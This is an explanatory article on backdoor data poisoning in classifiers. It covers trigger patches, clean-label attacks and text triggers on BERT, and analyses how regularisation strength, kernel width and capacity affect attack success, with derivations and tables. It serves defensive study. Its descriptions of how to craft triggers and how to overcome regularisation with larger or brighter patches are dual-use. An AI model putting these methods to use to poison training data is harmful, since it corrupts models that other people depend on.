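# Training settings, clean accuracy and backdoor robustness in classifiers trained on poisoned data

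## What is a backdoor, and which training settings can a defender choose?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. For example, it might sort photographs of road signs into "stop" and "speed limit", or film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. A training algorithm adjusts the program's numerical parameters until its answers match the labels on a large collection of examples, so anyone who can alter some of those examples can influence the rules the classifier learns. Researchers call this data poisoning. An attacker can use it to plant a backdoor, which is a hidden rule that makes the classifier give an answer the attacker chose, called the target class, whenever the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The classifier behaves normally on ordinary inputs.

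Whether the model learns the rule depends on the trigger and on how many examples the attacker can alter. It also depends on how heavily engineers penalise complicated solutions, how large a model they use and when they stop training. They make these choices every time they train a model, usually with only accuracy in mind.

### A white square in the corner

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, in greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, took 8,000 of these images for training and poisoned 400 (5%) of them. They drew a white 3-by-3-pixel square in the bottom-right corner of each poisoned image and changed its label to 0, so a 7 with the square was labelled 0. They then trained a logistic regression, a very simple classifier that has one weight per pixel for each class and scores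 each class by adding up the weighted pixels.

This classifier got 90.05% of 2,000 test digits right when trained on untouched data and 90.10% when trained on the poisoned data. But when Khan and Abusager stamped the square onto test digits other than 0, the poisoned classifier labelled 98.56% of them as 0.

Corner pixels are almost always black in real digits, so they don't help identify the digit, and the clean examples barely constrain their weights. The 400 poisoned images all have white pixels there and the label 0. The simplest way to fit them is to give those nine pixels weights in favour of 0 that are large enough to outweigh the strokes of a 7. These weights affect nearly all clean digits the same way, because the corner is black in those images.

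Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced the patch attack in *BadNets* (2017). Their trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in the same corner of each digit image. They tested the single-pixel attack on a small neural network in 90 versions, one for every pairing of a true digit with a false label. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of the stamped digits. For American traffic signs, they used a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger, and the traffic-sign network classified 90.3% of the stamped stop signs as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

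### Who controls the data, and who controls the training

In that experiment the attacker also did the training. Gu and colleagues assumed a customer who pays an outside company to train a network and checks only its accuracy on delivery. They mention that some versions of the digit attack worked only after they changed the step size and batch size, which their attacker was free to do. An attacker can't change these settings if the defender trains the model in-house.

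An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data alone. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked face-recognition systems, assuming the attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data. Adding about 50 poisoned images to roughly 600,000 clean ones gave an attack success rate above 90%. In a physical version of the attack, the trigger was an ordinary pair of reading glasses.

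In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) assume that the attacker controls part of the data and the defender controls the training, as the defender must if training settings are to count as a defence. The data might come from social media or crowd workers, so each further poisoned example takes the attacker more effort in creating fake accounts and evading moderation. The defender does not know what the trigger looks like, or whether there is one.

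In other attacks, the victim does not choose the training settings and so cannot use them as a defense. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024), the attacker picks the learning rate and training length and hands over a finished model. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) plant a backdoor by editing a network's weights after training.

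In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the American standards agency NIST (2025) lists a few real poisoning incidents: Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, mass mailings meant to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and doctored ransomware samples sent to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from new inputs after release. In 2023, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov knew of no public case of a backdoor attack on a production model. The evidence on training settings therefore comes from experiments in which researchers act as both attacker and defender.

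### Poisoning that lowers accuracy, and poisoning that does not

Older poisoning attacks aim to reduce a classifier's overall performance. The crudest method, label flipping, leaves the images unchanged and gives some of them wrong labels at random. When Khan and Abusager flipped 20% of the labels, the accuracy of their logistic regression fell from 90.05% to 83.00%. A defender usually notices such a drop because, as NIST points out, it shows up in the standard performance measures, but a backdoor barely changes those measures.

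Resistance to one kind of attack does not reliably predict resistance to the other. Khan and Abusager also trained a random forest, a set of 100 decision trees that vote. Flipping 20% of the labels lowered its accuracy only from 94.75% to 94.00%. But with the white square on only 5% of the training images, it gave the attacker's label to every stamped test digit. A plausible reason is that random wrong labels conflict and mostly cancel out in the vote, whereas the poisoned images all pair the square with the attacker's label.

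In the attacks described so far, the attacker changes the label along with the image. This is effective, but anyone who checks a 7 labeled 0 can see that it is wrong. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) measured how easily such images can be found. They hid 100 poisoned images among 50,000 and ranked all of them by how badly a small trusted classifier fitted their labels. The worst 300 included about 20 of the poisoned images, while a random draw of 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

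An attacker can avoid this by poisoning only images that already belong to the target class and leaving their labels correct. Surveys such as *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) call this a clean-label attack, and call attacks that use incorrect labels dirty-label. Some attackers are limited to clean-label attacks because they don't control the labels. NIST gives the example of malware files, which anyone can submit but which antivirus software labels.

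The correct-label attack largely fails if the attacker only stamps a patch on the images. Tsipras and colleagues stamped up to a quarter of the target class's images, and the attack success rate passed 50% for only one class. When a picture of a bird is labelled "bird", the classifier can learn the label from the bird, so the patch adds nothing. They then distorted the poisoned images slightly, which made the bird hard for a machine to recognise but still visible to a person, and the patch became the easier cue. In *Checkerboard* (2026), this competition between the trigger and the image's genuine content is still the main obstacle for attackers. The paper tackles it with a fixed pattern that needs no training of its own.

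### Measuring a backdoor

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered or added. Comparing rates requires some care because an attacker can either add poisoned copies or replace the originals. Gu and colleagues added copies and kept the originals, so ten copies for every hundred originals gives a rate of 10/110, or 9.1%. Replacing ten of the hundred would give a rate of 10%.

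Clean accuracy is the share of untouched test inputs that the classifier gets right. The attack success rate (some papers call it backdoor accuracy) is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the target label. Tsipras and colleagues write it as a conditional probability:

attack success rate = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ]

Here f is the trained classifier, T is the operation that adds the trigger to an input x, y is the true class and t is the target class. The condition y ≠ t excludes inputs that already belong to the target class. Without it, a classifier with no backdoor would score 10% on ten equally common classes just by classifying inputs from the target class correctly.

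Even with that correction, the baseline should be above zero, because a clean model misclassifies some inputs as the target class. Adding the trigger can also damage the input and cause more of these errors. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, checked this by running triggered sentences through models trained without poisoned data. They used BERT, a language model then in wide use, to classify film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative.

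| Trigger | Clean model gives target label | Poisoned model gives target label | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An inserted word | 8.92% | 100% | 91.08 |
| A particular sentence structure | 25.46% | 98.18% | 72.72 |
| Rewriting in the style of poetry | 79.45% | 93.35% | 13.90 |

All three attacks have very high success rates on the poisoned model, but the poetry trigger also produced the target label four times out of five on a model with no backdoor. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the rewriting, which made some sentences so odd that any model would have trouble classifying them and changed the meaning of others so that the target label was correct. They propose reporting the difference in success rate between the poisoned and clean models, which they call the attack success rate difference. Image triggers can have the same problem. Those in *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor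 Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (2022) reached success rates of up to 45.65% on a clean model and up to 98.98% after poisoning.

If a defender changes a setting and the poetry trigger's success rate falls from 93% to 80%, the change may have removed the whole backdoor, even though the drop is small. This would be the case if a clean model trained under the same settings also put 80% of the triggered inputs in the target class. The clean model must share those settings for the comparison to be fair, because a setting that makes a classifier worse in general also changes how often it picks the target class by mistake.

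### The settings

Engineers call these choices hyperparameters, to distinguish them from the parameters that training adjusts. Most of them affect how complex a rule the classifier can learn. In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) argue that complexity is what matters, because a more complex classifier can give more importance to unusual examples, including poisoned ones.

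Regularisation strength, λ, is the most direct control. Training looks for the weights w that minimise

(loss on the training examples) + λ · ‖w‖²

The loss measures how badly the classifier fits the labels, and ‖w‖², the sum of the squared weights, is a common penalty for complexity. A larger λ penalises large weights more, so the classifier is simpler. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, the support vector classifier instead has a setting named C, which is inversely proportional to regularisation strength. Lowering C from 1 to 0.01 therefore makes regularisation a hundred times stronger. Mistaking C for λ would reverse any conclusion about how regularisation affects robustness.

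Kernel width applies to classifiers that label a new input by its similarity to training examples. A common measure of similarity is k = exp(−γr²), where r is the distance between two inputs. A small γ gives a wide kernel, in which each example's influence reaches far, and a simpler classifier. The white square shows the size of the effect. It turns nine pixels from 0 to 1, so r² between a digit and its stamped copy is 9. At γ = 0.0005 their similarity is exp(−0.0045), or 0.996, and the two are practically the same input. At γ = 0.05 it is 0.64. (Cinà and colleagues used these two values as the ends of their range for MNIST.)

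Capacity is how many different patterns a model can fit. A defender can reduce it by choosing a smaller network, or by freezing most of a large network's parameters and training only the rest. ResNet-18, a common small image network, has about 11 million parameters. Training length is the number of epochs, or passes over the training data. Stopping sooner generally produces a simpler classifier because the parameters have had less time to adapt to individual examples.

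The learning rate is the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and the batch size is the number of examples that the algorithm averages over before making one. Raising or lowering either setting doesn't reliably produce a simpler model. With 50,000 training images, a batch size of 16 means 3,125 adjustments per epoch and a batch size of 256 means 196. Fewer or smaller adjustments tend to leave the model closer to its initial parameters, but large steps and small batches make training noisier, and noise can also keep a model from fitting fine detail.

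### What robustness costs

A defender wants high clean accuracy and a low attack success rate, and the two can pull against each other. Take three invented settings, each measured against the same trigger at the same poisoning rate:

| Invented setting | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% |
| B | 93% | 15% |
| C | 92% | 40% |

B dominates C, meaning that it is better on both accuracy and robustness, so a defender has no reason to choose C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because each is better on one measure. They form the accuracy-robustness frontier, the set of settings at which a defender can improve one measure only by worsening the other.

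The choice between A and B depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Moving from A to B lowers clean accuracy by 2 points and the attack success rate by 75 points. If all mistakes are equally bad, B becomes the better choice once about 2.6% of incoming inputs carry the trigger, which is a high rate. If a triggered mistake does a hundred times the harm of an ordinary one, B becomes the better choice once about one input in 3,750 carries the trigger. The frontier also depends on the trigger and the poisoning rate, so a setting that is on the frontier for a small patch may not be on it for a large one.

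Can one setting fit the clean task without fitting the trigger, and how much accuracy would it lose? Penalizing complexity may not be enough. A penalty ought to make the trigger not worth fitting, because the trigger appears in comparatively few examples while the clean task rests on thousands. But the trigger can be the easier pattern to learn. In Khan and Abusager's experiment, even logistic regression, a very simple classifier, learned a white square from 400 images without losing accuracy, and the square's nine reliably white pixels are a much easier cue than the shape of a handwritten 7.

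Cinà and colleagues nonetheless found, on several image tasks, ranges of settings where clean accuracy stayed high and the backdoor was weak, though these ranges shrank when the trigger was larger or more visible. Settings that resist backdoors may also reduce accuracy more for some classes than for others. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cat pictures from a training set and found that models trained with the most backdoor-resistant settings also did worse on cats. Rare clean examples can be hard for a training algorithm to distinguish from poisoned ones.

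## How do regularisation strength and kernel width change how fast a trigger is learned?

Attack success rate is measured after training, so it does not show how easily a classifier learned the trigger. Two classifiers can both reach 95% even if one needed every poisoned example and the other would have learned the trigger from a tenth of them. To tell such cases apart, Cinà and colleagues gave the poisoned examples zero weight at first, then raised it step by step and recorded how soon the trigger began to work. They presented the method at a workshop in 2021 and published the full study in a journal in 2024.

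### The backdoor learning curve

For each value of a number β between 0 and 1, training looks for the classifier weights w that minimise

L(clean, w) + β · L(poisoned, w) + λ · Ω(w)

The first term is the loss on the clean training examples, the second is the loss on the poisoned examples measured against the attacker's labels, and the third is the usual complexity penalty Ω(w), typically ‖w‖². The classifier learns from clean data alone at β = 0 and weights poisoned and clean examples equally at β = 1, as in ordinary training on a poisoned dataset. The solution for a given β is w*(β).

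The backdoor learning curve plots the loss of w*(β) on triggered test inputs, measured against the attacker's labels, as β goes from 0 to 1. It starts high because a clean classifier mostly predicts the true class, which counts as an error under those labels. This starting loss also shows how a clean model handles triggered inputs, a baseline that an attack success rate alone doesn't provide. The sooner the curve falls, the more easily the classifier learns the trigger.

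Cinà and colleagues illustrate this with a kernel classifier on a small two-dimensional dataset. At λ = 10 the triggered loss becomes low only when β is close to 1, whereas at λ = 1 it has already dropped at small β.

An invented case with a single weight shows why. Suppose one pixel is black in every clean image and white in 150 poisoned ones. The attacker wants poisoned images to score 1, the rest of the image contributes nothing to the score, and the loss is the squared error. The clean images then place no constraint on v, the weight of that pixel, so training chooses v to minimise

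β · 150 · (1 − v)² + λv²

The minimum is at v = 150β / (150β + λ). When λ = 1, v reaches 0.6 at β = 0.01, but when λ = 1,000 it reaches only 0.13 even at β = 1. Here v depends only on the ratio of the number of poisoned examples to λ, so an attacker who plants ten times as many examples cancels a tenfold increase in λ.

### The slope at the start of the curve

Plotting the whole curve requires training a classifier for every value of β, but its steepness at β = 0, called the backdoor learning slope, can be found by differentiation after training only the clean classifier.

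At the minimum, the gradient of the objective with respect to the weights is zero:

∇L(clean, w*) + β∇L(poisoned, w*) + λ∇Ω(w*) = 0

This has to stay true as β changes, with w* shifting to keep it so. Differentiating both sides with respect to β gives

∇L(poisoned, w*) + H · dw*/dβ = 0

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole objective. It measures how stiffly the objective holds the weights in place. Solving for the movement of the weights gives

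dw*/dβ = −H⁻¹ ∇L(poisoned, w*)

The chain rule then turns movement of the weights into change in the triggered test loss:

∂L/∂β = −∇L(triggered, w*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(poisoned, w*)

At β = 0, the weights and H both come from the clean classifier, and the poisoned examples affect the calculation only through the gradient of their loss with respect to the weights. With Ω(w) = ‖w‖², H is the curvature of the clean loss plus 2λ in every direction, so the same gradient moves the weights less when λ is larger.

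The derivation assumes a smooth loss and a unique minimum. Logistic regression and the ridge classifier (which fits the labels by squared error, with a penalty on the weights) satisfy both conditions when λ is positive. The usual loss for a support vector machine (SVM) has a corner, so the formula holds for SVMs only between corners.

Koh and Liang used the same expression in 2017 for a different purpose. Their influence function estimates, without retraining, how the loss on one test input would change if one training example were given slightly more weight. The backdoor learning slope is the sum of these influences over every pair of a poisoned training example and a triggered test input.

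Raw slopes can take any value, and a fast-falling curve has a negative one. Cinà and colleagues therefore flip the sign and squeeze the result into the range from −1 to 1:

θ = −(2/π) · arctan(∂L/∂β at β = 0)

A θ near 0 means that the triggered loss hardly moves when the poisoned examples begin to count, and a θ near 1 means that it plunges. In the one-weight case the slope works out at −300/λ, which gives these values:

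| λ | Weight v at β = 1 | Triggered loss at β = 1 | Slope at β = 0 | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.76 | −0.3 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.16 | −3 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.00004 | −300 | 0.998 |

The rescaling only partly achieves its purpose of making classifiers comparable. The arctangent of a small slope nearly equals the slope, so the rescaling does little more than multiply it by 2/π, and θ still depends on the units of the loss. On MNIST, the plotted values of θ go down to about 10⁻⁷ for the ridge classifier but only to about 10⁻⁴ for logistic regression, which uses a different loss. θ is therefore safer for ranking settings of one classifier than for comparing two kinds of classifier.

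### How far the weights move

Two further numbers track what happens to the classifier itself as β rises. The first is the length of the weight vector:

ρ = ‖w*(β)‖

This is the quantity that the regularisation penalty holds down, and so it stands for complexity. The second measures how far the weight vector has turned from its clean direction w₀ = w*(0):

ν = ½ · (1 − cosine of the angle between w₀ and w*(β))

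ν is 0 if the direction has not changed, ½ if the new vector is at right angles to the old one and 1 if it points the opposite way. Doubling every weight would double ρ and leave ν at 0. For a linear classifier without an offset, such a doubling changes no answers at all, because only the direction of the weights decides which side of the boundary an input falls on.

### What the study trained

Cinà and colleagues used small two-class classification tasks, each with 1,500 training and 500 test images. Three pairs of classes came from MNIST (7 and 1, 3 and 0, 5 and 2). Three came from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs (airplane and frog, bird and dog, airplane and truck). Another three came from Imagenette, which has ten classes of larger photographs, including tench (a fish) and garbage truck.

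The simple classifiers trained were logistic regression, a ridge classifier, a linear SVM and an SVM with the RBF kernel exp(−γr²). On MNIST, they learned directly from pixel values between 0 and 1. For the photographs, they learned from features extracted by AlexNet, a network already trained on other images.

The default poisoning rate was 10%, or about 150 images. The trigger was a random patch in the bottom-right corner, 3 by 3 pixels on MNIST and 8 by 8 on CIFAR-10. On Imagenette it was a faint pattern over the whole image, and the parameter c_m set its maximum intensity.

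The journal version lists ten values of λ between 0.0001 and 100 for the three linear classifiers, with the range extended down to 0.00001 on Imagenette. For the RBF kernel, it lists ten values of λ between 0.1 and 100, combined with five of γ, giving 50 settings. The γ values range from 0.0005 to 0.05 on MNIST, from 0.0001 to 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.00001 to 0.001 on Imagenette.

The attack aims to make the classifier label triggered 7s as 1s and triggered 1s as 7s. Each class has its own patch because, in a linear classifier, a patch adds the same amount to the score of every image that carries it. A single patch could therefore push 7s towards 1 or 1s towards 7, but not both.

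With two classes, every mistake on a triggered image counts as a success for the attacker. A classifier that guessed at random would have an attack success rate of 50%, as would one that always gave the same answer on a balanced test set. A rate of 3% is therefore strong evidence of robustness, because the classifier still got 97% of the triggered images right.

### Stronger regularisation, weaker backdoor

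The 2021 workshop version by Cinà and colleagues gives attack success rates for each linear classifier at one strong and one weak regularisation setting. On MNIST, the strong and weak values of λ were 10 and 0.01 for logistic regression, 100 and 0.1 for the SVM, and 1,000 and 1 for the ridge classifier. On CIFAR-10, they were 1,000 and 0.1, 10,000 and 0.1, and 10,000 and 100, in the same order. Each cell below lists the figure for strong regularisation first.

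| Task | Logistic regression | Linear SVM | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 1 | 28% → 96% | 19% → 96% | 3% → 100% |
| 3 and 0 | 26% → 97% | 7% → 97% | 2% → 100% |
| 5 and 2 | 31% → 92% | 9% → 91% | 5% → 99% |
| Airplane and frog | 42% → 93% | 32% → 92% | 27% → 95% |
| Airplane and truck | 45% → 89% | 31% → 87% | 27% → 93% |
| Bird and dog | 41% → 85% | 36% → 85% | 33% → 90% |

Weakening the regularisation raised the attack success rate by at least 44 percentage points in all 18 comparisons. With strong regularisation, the attack was least successful against the ridge classifier on MNIST. On the photographs, it still worked on 27% to 45% of triggered images. That is much weaker than an attack that works on 90%, but most defenders would still consider it harmful. The comparisons cover only two regularisation settings from a longer range, so a larger λ might have reduced the success rate further,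 especially for logistic regression.

Clean accuracy was above 90% at every setting in the workshop version except one, an RBF kernel with γ = 0.05 and λ = 10, where it was 75%. That supports the study's central claim that some settings keep clean accuracy high while the backdoor stays weak. But it doesn't show how much clean accuracy those settings lose, since a fall from 99% to 91% would stay above the threshold and a defender would notice it. The ridge results on MNIST are stronger evidence that the loss is small, because a classifier that gets 95% to 98% of the stamped digits right can't have lost much of its ability to recognise digits.

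Cinà and colleagues drew curves at poisoning rates of 1%, 10% and 20%, and every curve was steeper at higher rates. A sufficiently complex classifier learned the trigger quickly even at 1%, or about 15 images. The clean loss of such classifiers hardly changed at any of the three rates.

### A sentence that points the wrong way

One sentence in the journal version contradicts these results. Cinà and colleagues describe a region of high clean accuracy and low attack success, then write that for linear classifiers "this region equals low-regularized classifiers". Yet they conclude in the same article that designers should regularise as much as accuracy allows. A reader who followed the quoted sentence would choose a small λ, for which the table above shows an attack success rate between 85% and 100%.

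The workshop paper places the good region at small λ and small γ, and in the same sentence calls the classifiers there strongly regularised. This is almost certainly a slip, probably caused by confusing λ with its inverse, C, since small values mean strong regularisation for C but not for λ. The poster that Cinà and colleagues made for the workshop uses C throughout. It places the good region at small C and small γ, which means strong regularisation and a wide kernel, and reports similar results for the linear classifiers.

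Other parts of the journal version show signs of the same confusion. Two captions call an SVM on MNIST with λ = 0.01 complex and an SVM with λ = 0.001 simple, which makes sense only if the numbers are values of C. The article also plots curves for linear classifiers at λ = 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, although its stated range stops at 100. If that range lists values of C, λ goes up to 10,000, or 100,000 on Imagenette, and nearly all the plotted values fall within the range. The direction of the effect is clear, but any particular λ taken from the article is worth checking against the published code.

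### What a wider kernel does

In both the text and the figures, the RBF kernel best combines clean accuracy and robustness at large λ and small γ. Cinà and colleagues confirmed this by training on the poisoned data at each combination of λ and γ for two class pairs (airplane and frog, tench and truck). Raising λ and lowering γ both helped, but λ had the larger effect.

A small γ makes the classifier behave almost like a linear one. When γr² is well below 1, the similarity exp(−γr²) is close to 1 − γr². The squared distance r² between two images x and x′ is ‖x‖² + ‖x′‖² − 2x·x′, where only the product x·x′ depends on both images together. A linear classifier uses this same product, but here it is multiplied by 2γ. When γ is small, the classifier therefore needs larger weights for the same effect, and λ penalises large weights. The result is roughly a linear SVM with regularisation strength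 λ/(2γ). At γ = 0.0005, λ = 1 acts like a strength of 1,000 in a linear SVM. As long as γr² stays well below 1, making γ ten times smaller has much the same effect as making λ ten times larger.

The approximation fails for narrow kernels, and γ and λ are then no longer interchangeable. If two digits differ by r² = 100, their similarity is 0.95 at γ = 0.0005 but 0.007 at γ = 0.05. At the larger γ, each training image has little effect on how the classifier treats anything but near-copies of that image, and a large λ limits even that effect. Combining strong regularisation with a narrow kernel therefore hurts accuracy, which probably explains the setting with 75% clean accuracy.

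The curves for airplane and frog also show a limit of inferring robustness from loss. At λ = 100 and γ = 0.001, the clean and triggered losses lie between roughly 0.4 and 1.2. At the same λ and γ = 0.0001, they all lie between about 0.8 and 1.1. Cinà and colleagues interpret the flatter curves and higher losses as a sign of greater robustness.

The usual SVM loss is exactly 1 for an input whose score is 0, so at the smaller γ nearly every score, clean or triggered, has shrunk towards zero. Shrinking all the scores equally flattens the loss curve without changing any predictions. The attack succeeds on an input when its score crosses zero, which happens when the trigger contributes more to the score than the picture's genuine content does.

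A flat curve or a small θ therefore needs to be read alongside an attack success rate. In the workshop version of the study, Cinà and colleagues plotted attack success against θ for the RBF kernel on airplane and frog, and the points lie roughly along the diagonal. Within that family of classifiers, a lower slope went with a weaker backdoor. This agreement makes the slope a candidate for choosing settings without training on poisoned data each time.

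### Does a classifier have to become more complex to learn a trigger?

Cinà and colleagues explain the robust region by arguing that a classifier must become considerably more complex to learn a backdoor, and that strong regularisation prevents this. For simple classifiers, the measurements of ρ and ν support their argument. In linear classifiers, ρ grew as β rose. On the digits 7 and 1, the weights of a logistic classifier rotated by about 66 degrees, which corresponds to a ν of about 0.3.

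A linear SVM on MNIST has one weight per pixel, so drawing the weights as an image shows where they grew. After poisoning, the values are high in the bottom-right corner, where the patch was.

An RBF classifier with a narrow kernel and weak regularisation learned the trigger without much growth in ρ because it was already flexible enough. With a wide kernel, ρ had to grow as it did in the linear classifiers. The pair 5 and 2 was an exception among the MNIST tasks, because the clean classifier was already fairly complex and poisoning did not make it more so. Growth in the weights is therefore a sign of poisoning only in classifiers that start out simple, and a defender who monitored ρ would miss backdoors in the most vulnerable classifiers.

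Cinà and colleagues also used influence functions to find the seven training images that most affected the prediction for each randomly chosen test image. Many of the seven carried the trigger when the classifier was complex, but not when it was simple, which suggests that the simple classifiers based their predictions mainly on clean examples.

### Larger and more visible triggers

An attacker who expects strong regularisation can plant a stronger trigger. Cinà and colleagues doubled the patch's side length, to 6 by 6 pixels on MNIST and 16 by 16 on CIFAR-10, and raised the intensity of the Imagenette pattern from c_m = 10, which is almost imperceptible, to 75. With these stronger triggers, the curves fell faster and fewer settings combined high clean accuracy with a weak backdoor.

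Extending the one-weight case to a patch shows how a larger or brighter trigger helps the attacker. To add a total of s to the score, a patch of n white pixels needs a weight of s/n on each pixel, so the penalty is λ · n · (s/n)², or λs²/n. Using four times as many pixels cuts the penalty for the same s to a quarter, as would cutting λ to a quarter. Doubling the pixels' brightness has the same effect, because the weights can be half as large. This arithmetic applies to linear classifiers that work on raw pixels, as on MNIST. The photographs are first passed through AlexNet, whose features need not grow in proportion to the patch.

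On some tasks, the robust region disappeared when the trigger was larger or more visible. With the 8-by-8 patch on airplane and frog, some settings of the linear SVM kept attack success close to zero. With the 16-by-16 patch, the lowest plotted attack success was about 50%, so none of the settings offered real protection. For the ridge classifier on tench and truck, the lowest attack success rose from near zero with the faint pattern to more than 50% with the visible one.

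Part of this effect may not come from the backdoor. A 16-by-16 patch covers a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image and can cause mistakes by hiding the frog, and in a two-class task those mistakes count as successful attacks. Even so, the journal version's description of a "wide region" of safe settings fits the weaker triggers better than the stronger ones. Regularising as much as accuracy allows is sound advice against a small or faint trigger, but it does not guarantee protection, because the defender does not know how large or visible the attacker's trigger is.

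A larger or brighter trigger helps the attacker, but it is also easier for a person or a filter to spot in the training data. Strong regularisation therefore at least forces the attacker towards triggers that are harder to hide.

### Why the slope says little about neural networks

The workshop version left open whether these findings extend to deep networks. When Cinà and colleagues later added two of them, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, the formula for the slope no longer worked. It assumes one minimum that shifts smoothly as β grows. A deep network has many minima, training usually stops before it reaches any of them, and Basu, Pope and Feizi had found in 2021 that influence functions are unreliable in such models. So they estimated the slope from two trained networks instead, one at β = 0 and one at a small value h:

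∂L/∂β ≈ [L(w*(h)) − L(w*(0))] / h

With h = 0.01, θ was between 0.9955 and 0.9992 for all eight combinations of network, training length and poisoning rate, while the attack success rate ranged from 42% to 95%. Ranking the combinations by θ also put some in the wrong order, as a network with an attack success rate of 53% had a higher θ than one with 94%.

Much of this comes from the arctangent, which is nearly flat for steep slopes. Inverting it gives slopes of about −140 and −800 at the two ends, so an almost sixfold difference takes up less than 0.004 on the scale of θ. The slopes are steep because the networks learn the trigger fast. Multiplied by h, they correspond to drops of about 1.4 and 8 in the triggered loss, when each poisoned example has only a hundredth of the weight of a clean one. Chance adds to the problem, because two training runs never end in quite the same place and dividing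 by 0.01 makes any accidental difference in loss a hundred times larger.

A larger h spreads the values out somewhat. At h = 1 they range from 0.90 to 0.94, but the estimate is then the total drop across the whole curve, not the slope at its start. It also requires training a network on the fully poisoned data, and the attack success rate can be measured directly on that network.

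## Why does a smoother classifier ignore a small group of poisoned examples?

Cinà and colleagues found that strong regularisation and a wide kernel both weaken backdoors in support vector machines. Kernel ridge regression, the kernel version of the ridge classifier, helps explain why. Its solution is an explicit formula, so in simple cases we can calculate exactly how many poisoned examples an attacker needs.

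### How much one example can contribute

Kernel ridge regression gives each training example xᵢ a coefficient αᵢ and scores a new input x by

f(x) = Σ αᵢ · k(x, xᵢ)

where k is the similarity between two inputs. With labels of −1 and +1, the sign of the score is the predicted class. Training solves (K + nλI)α = y, where K holds the similarities between all pairs of training examples, n is their number and y is the list of labels. For a single example, this equation reads

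f(xᵢ) + nλ · αᵢ = yᵢ

An example's coefficient is its remaining error, yᵢ − f(xᵢ), divided by nλ. If a poisoned example has the label +1 and the classifier scores it at −1, its error is 2 and its coefficient is 2/(nλ), which is 0.2 when nλ = 10 and 0.02 when nλ = 100, however unusual the example is. Strong regularisation limits how much each example can add to the score, so a small group has to be far from everything else to have much effect.

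Let c = nλ, since this product appears throughout what follows. It corresponds to λ in the earlier one-pixel example, where the penalty was weighed against the total loss rather than the average loss.

### A cluster of identical poisoned examples

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, works out the effect of m poisoned examples that all sit at practically the same point and share the label y. Because they are identical, they have the same coefficient α, and the training equation reduces to α(c + km) = y. Here k is the similarity of the point to itself, which is 1 for the exponential kernel. If a triggered test input has similarity k₀ to the cluster, the poison shifts its score by

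Δf = k₀ · y · m / (c + k·m)

With k₀ = k = 1 and c = 10, one poisoned example shifts the score by 0.09, ten shift it by 0.5 and a hundred by 0.91. The shift grows in proportion to m while m is far below c/k, then levels off at k₀y/k. At c = 100, a shift of 0.09 takes ten examples instead of one.

Granziol derives this formula by assuming that the clean examples have no influence at the trigger. If this were exactly true, the score there would start at 0, and a single poisoned example would make it positive at any λ. Stronger regularisation would shrink the score without changing the predicted class. The formula therefore describes how the poison's effect grows, but not why a classifier would ignore a small group.

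### Putting the clean examples back

The following calculation is not in Granziol's paper. Suppose n_c clean examples sit at one point with the label −1, and m poisoned examples sit at another with the label +1. The clean examples might be 7s, and the poisoned examples 7s with the white square. The similarity between the two points is q = exp(−γr²), where r is the distance that the trigger moves an image. Test inputs with the trigger land on the poisoned point.

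Let a be the sum of the clean coefficients and b the sum of the poisoned ones. The training equations for the two groups are

(1 + c/n_c) · a + q · b = −1

q · a + (1 + c/m) · b = 1

The score of a triggered input is b + qa. Solving the two equations gives

b + qa = (1 + c/n_c − q² − qc/m) / [(1 + c/n_c)(1 + c/m) − q²]

The denominator is always positive, so the trigger works only if the numerator is positive too, which means

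m > cq / (1 + c/n_c − q²)

This is the number of poisoned examples the attacker has to exceed when there are 450 clean ones:

| Similarity q | c = 1 | c = 10 | c = 100 | Limit as c grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 8.2 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 6.5 | 51 | 225 |
| 0.9 | 4.7 | 42 | 218 | 405 |
| 0.99 | 45 | 235 | 409 | 446 |

(The table treats c as fixed, although n strictly grows a little with every poisoned example.)

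The classifier ignores the small group of poisoned examples when the clean examples are similar enough to an image with the trigger to outweigh the poisoned ones. With a wide kernel, 450 clean 7s all lower the score of a 7 with a white square. With a narrow kernel, the clean 7s have little influence on that score, so a handful of poisoned images determine the classification.

### How λ and kernel width work together

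Taking the reciprocal of the threshold m* separates the two settings:

1/m* = (1 − q²)/(qc) + 1/(q·n_c)

The threshold is therefore always below both qc/(1 − q²) and q·n_c. The first limit rises with λ, but the second doesn't depend on it, so at q = 0.1 regularisation can't force the attacker to plant more than about 45 examples alongside the 450 clean ones. Widening the kernel raises both limits. As q approaches 1, the two points merge, and the attacker needs more poisoned examples than there are clean ones. But a wide kernel without regularisation gives no protection. If c is 0 and q is even slightly below 1, the classifier can fit both groups exactly, and one poisoned example is enough.

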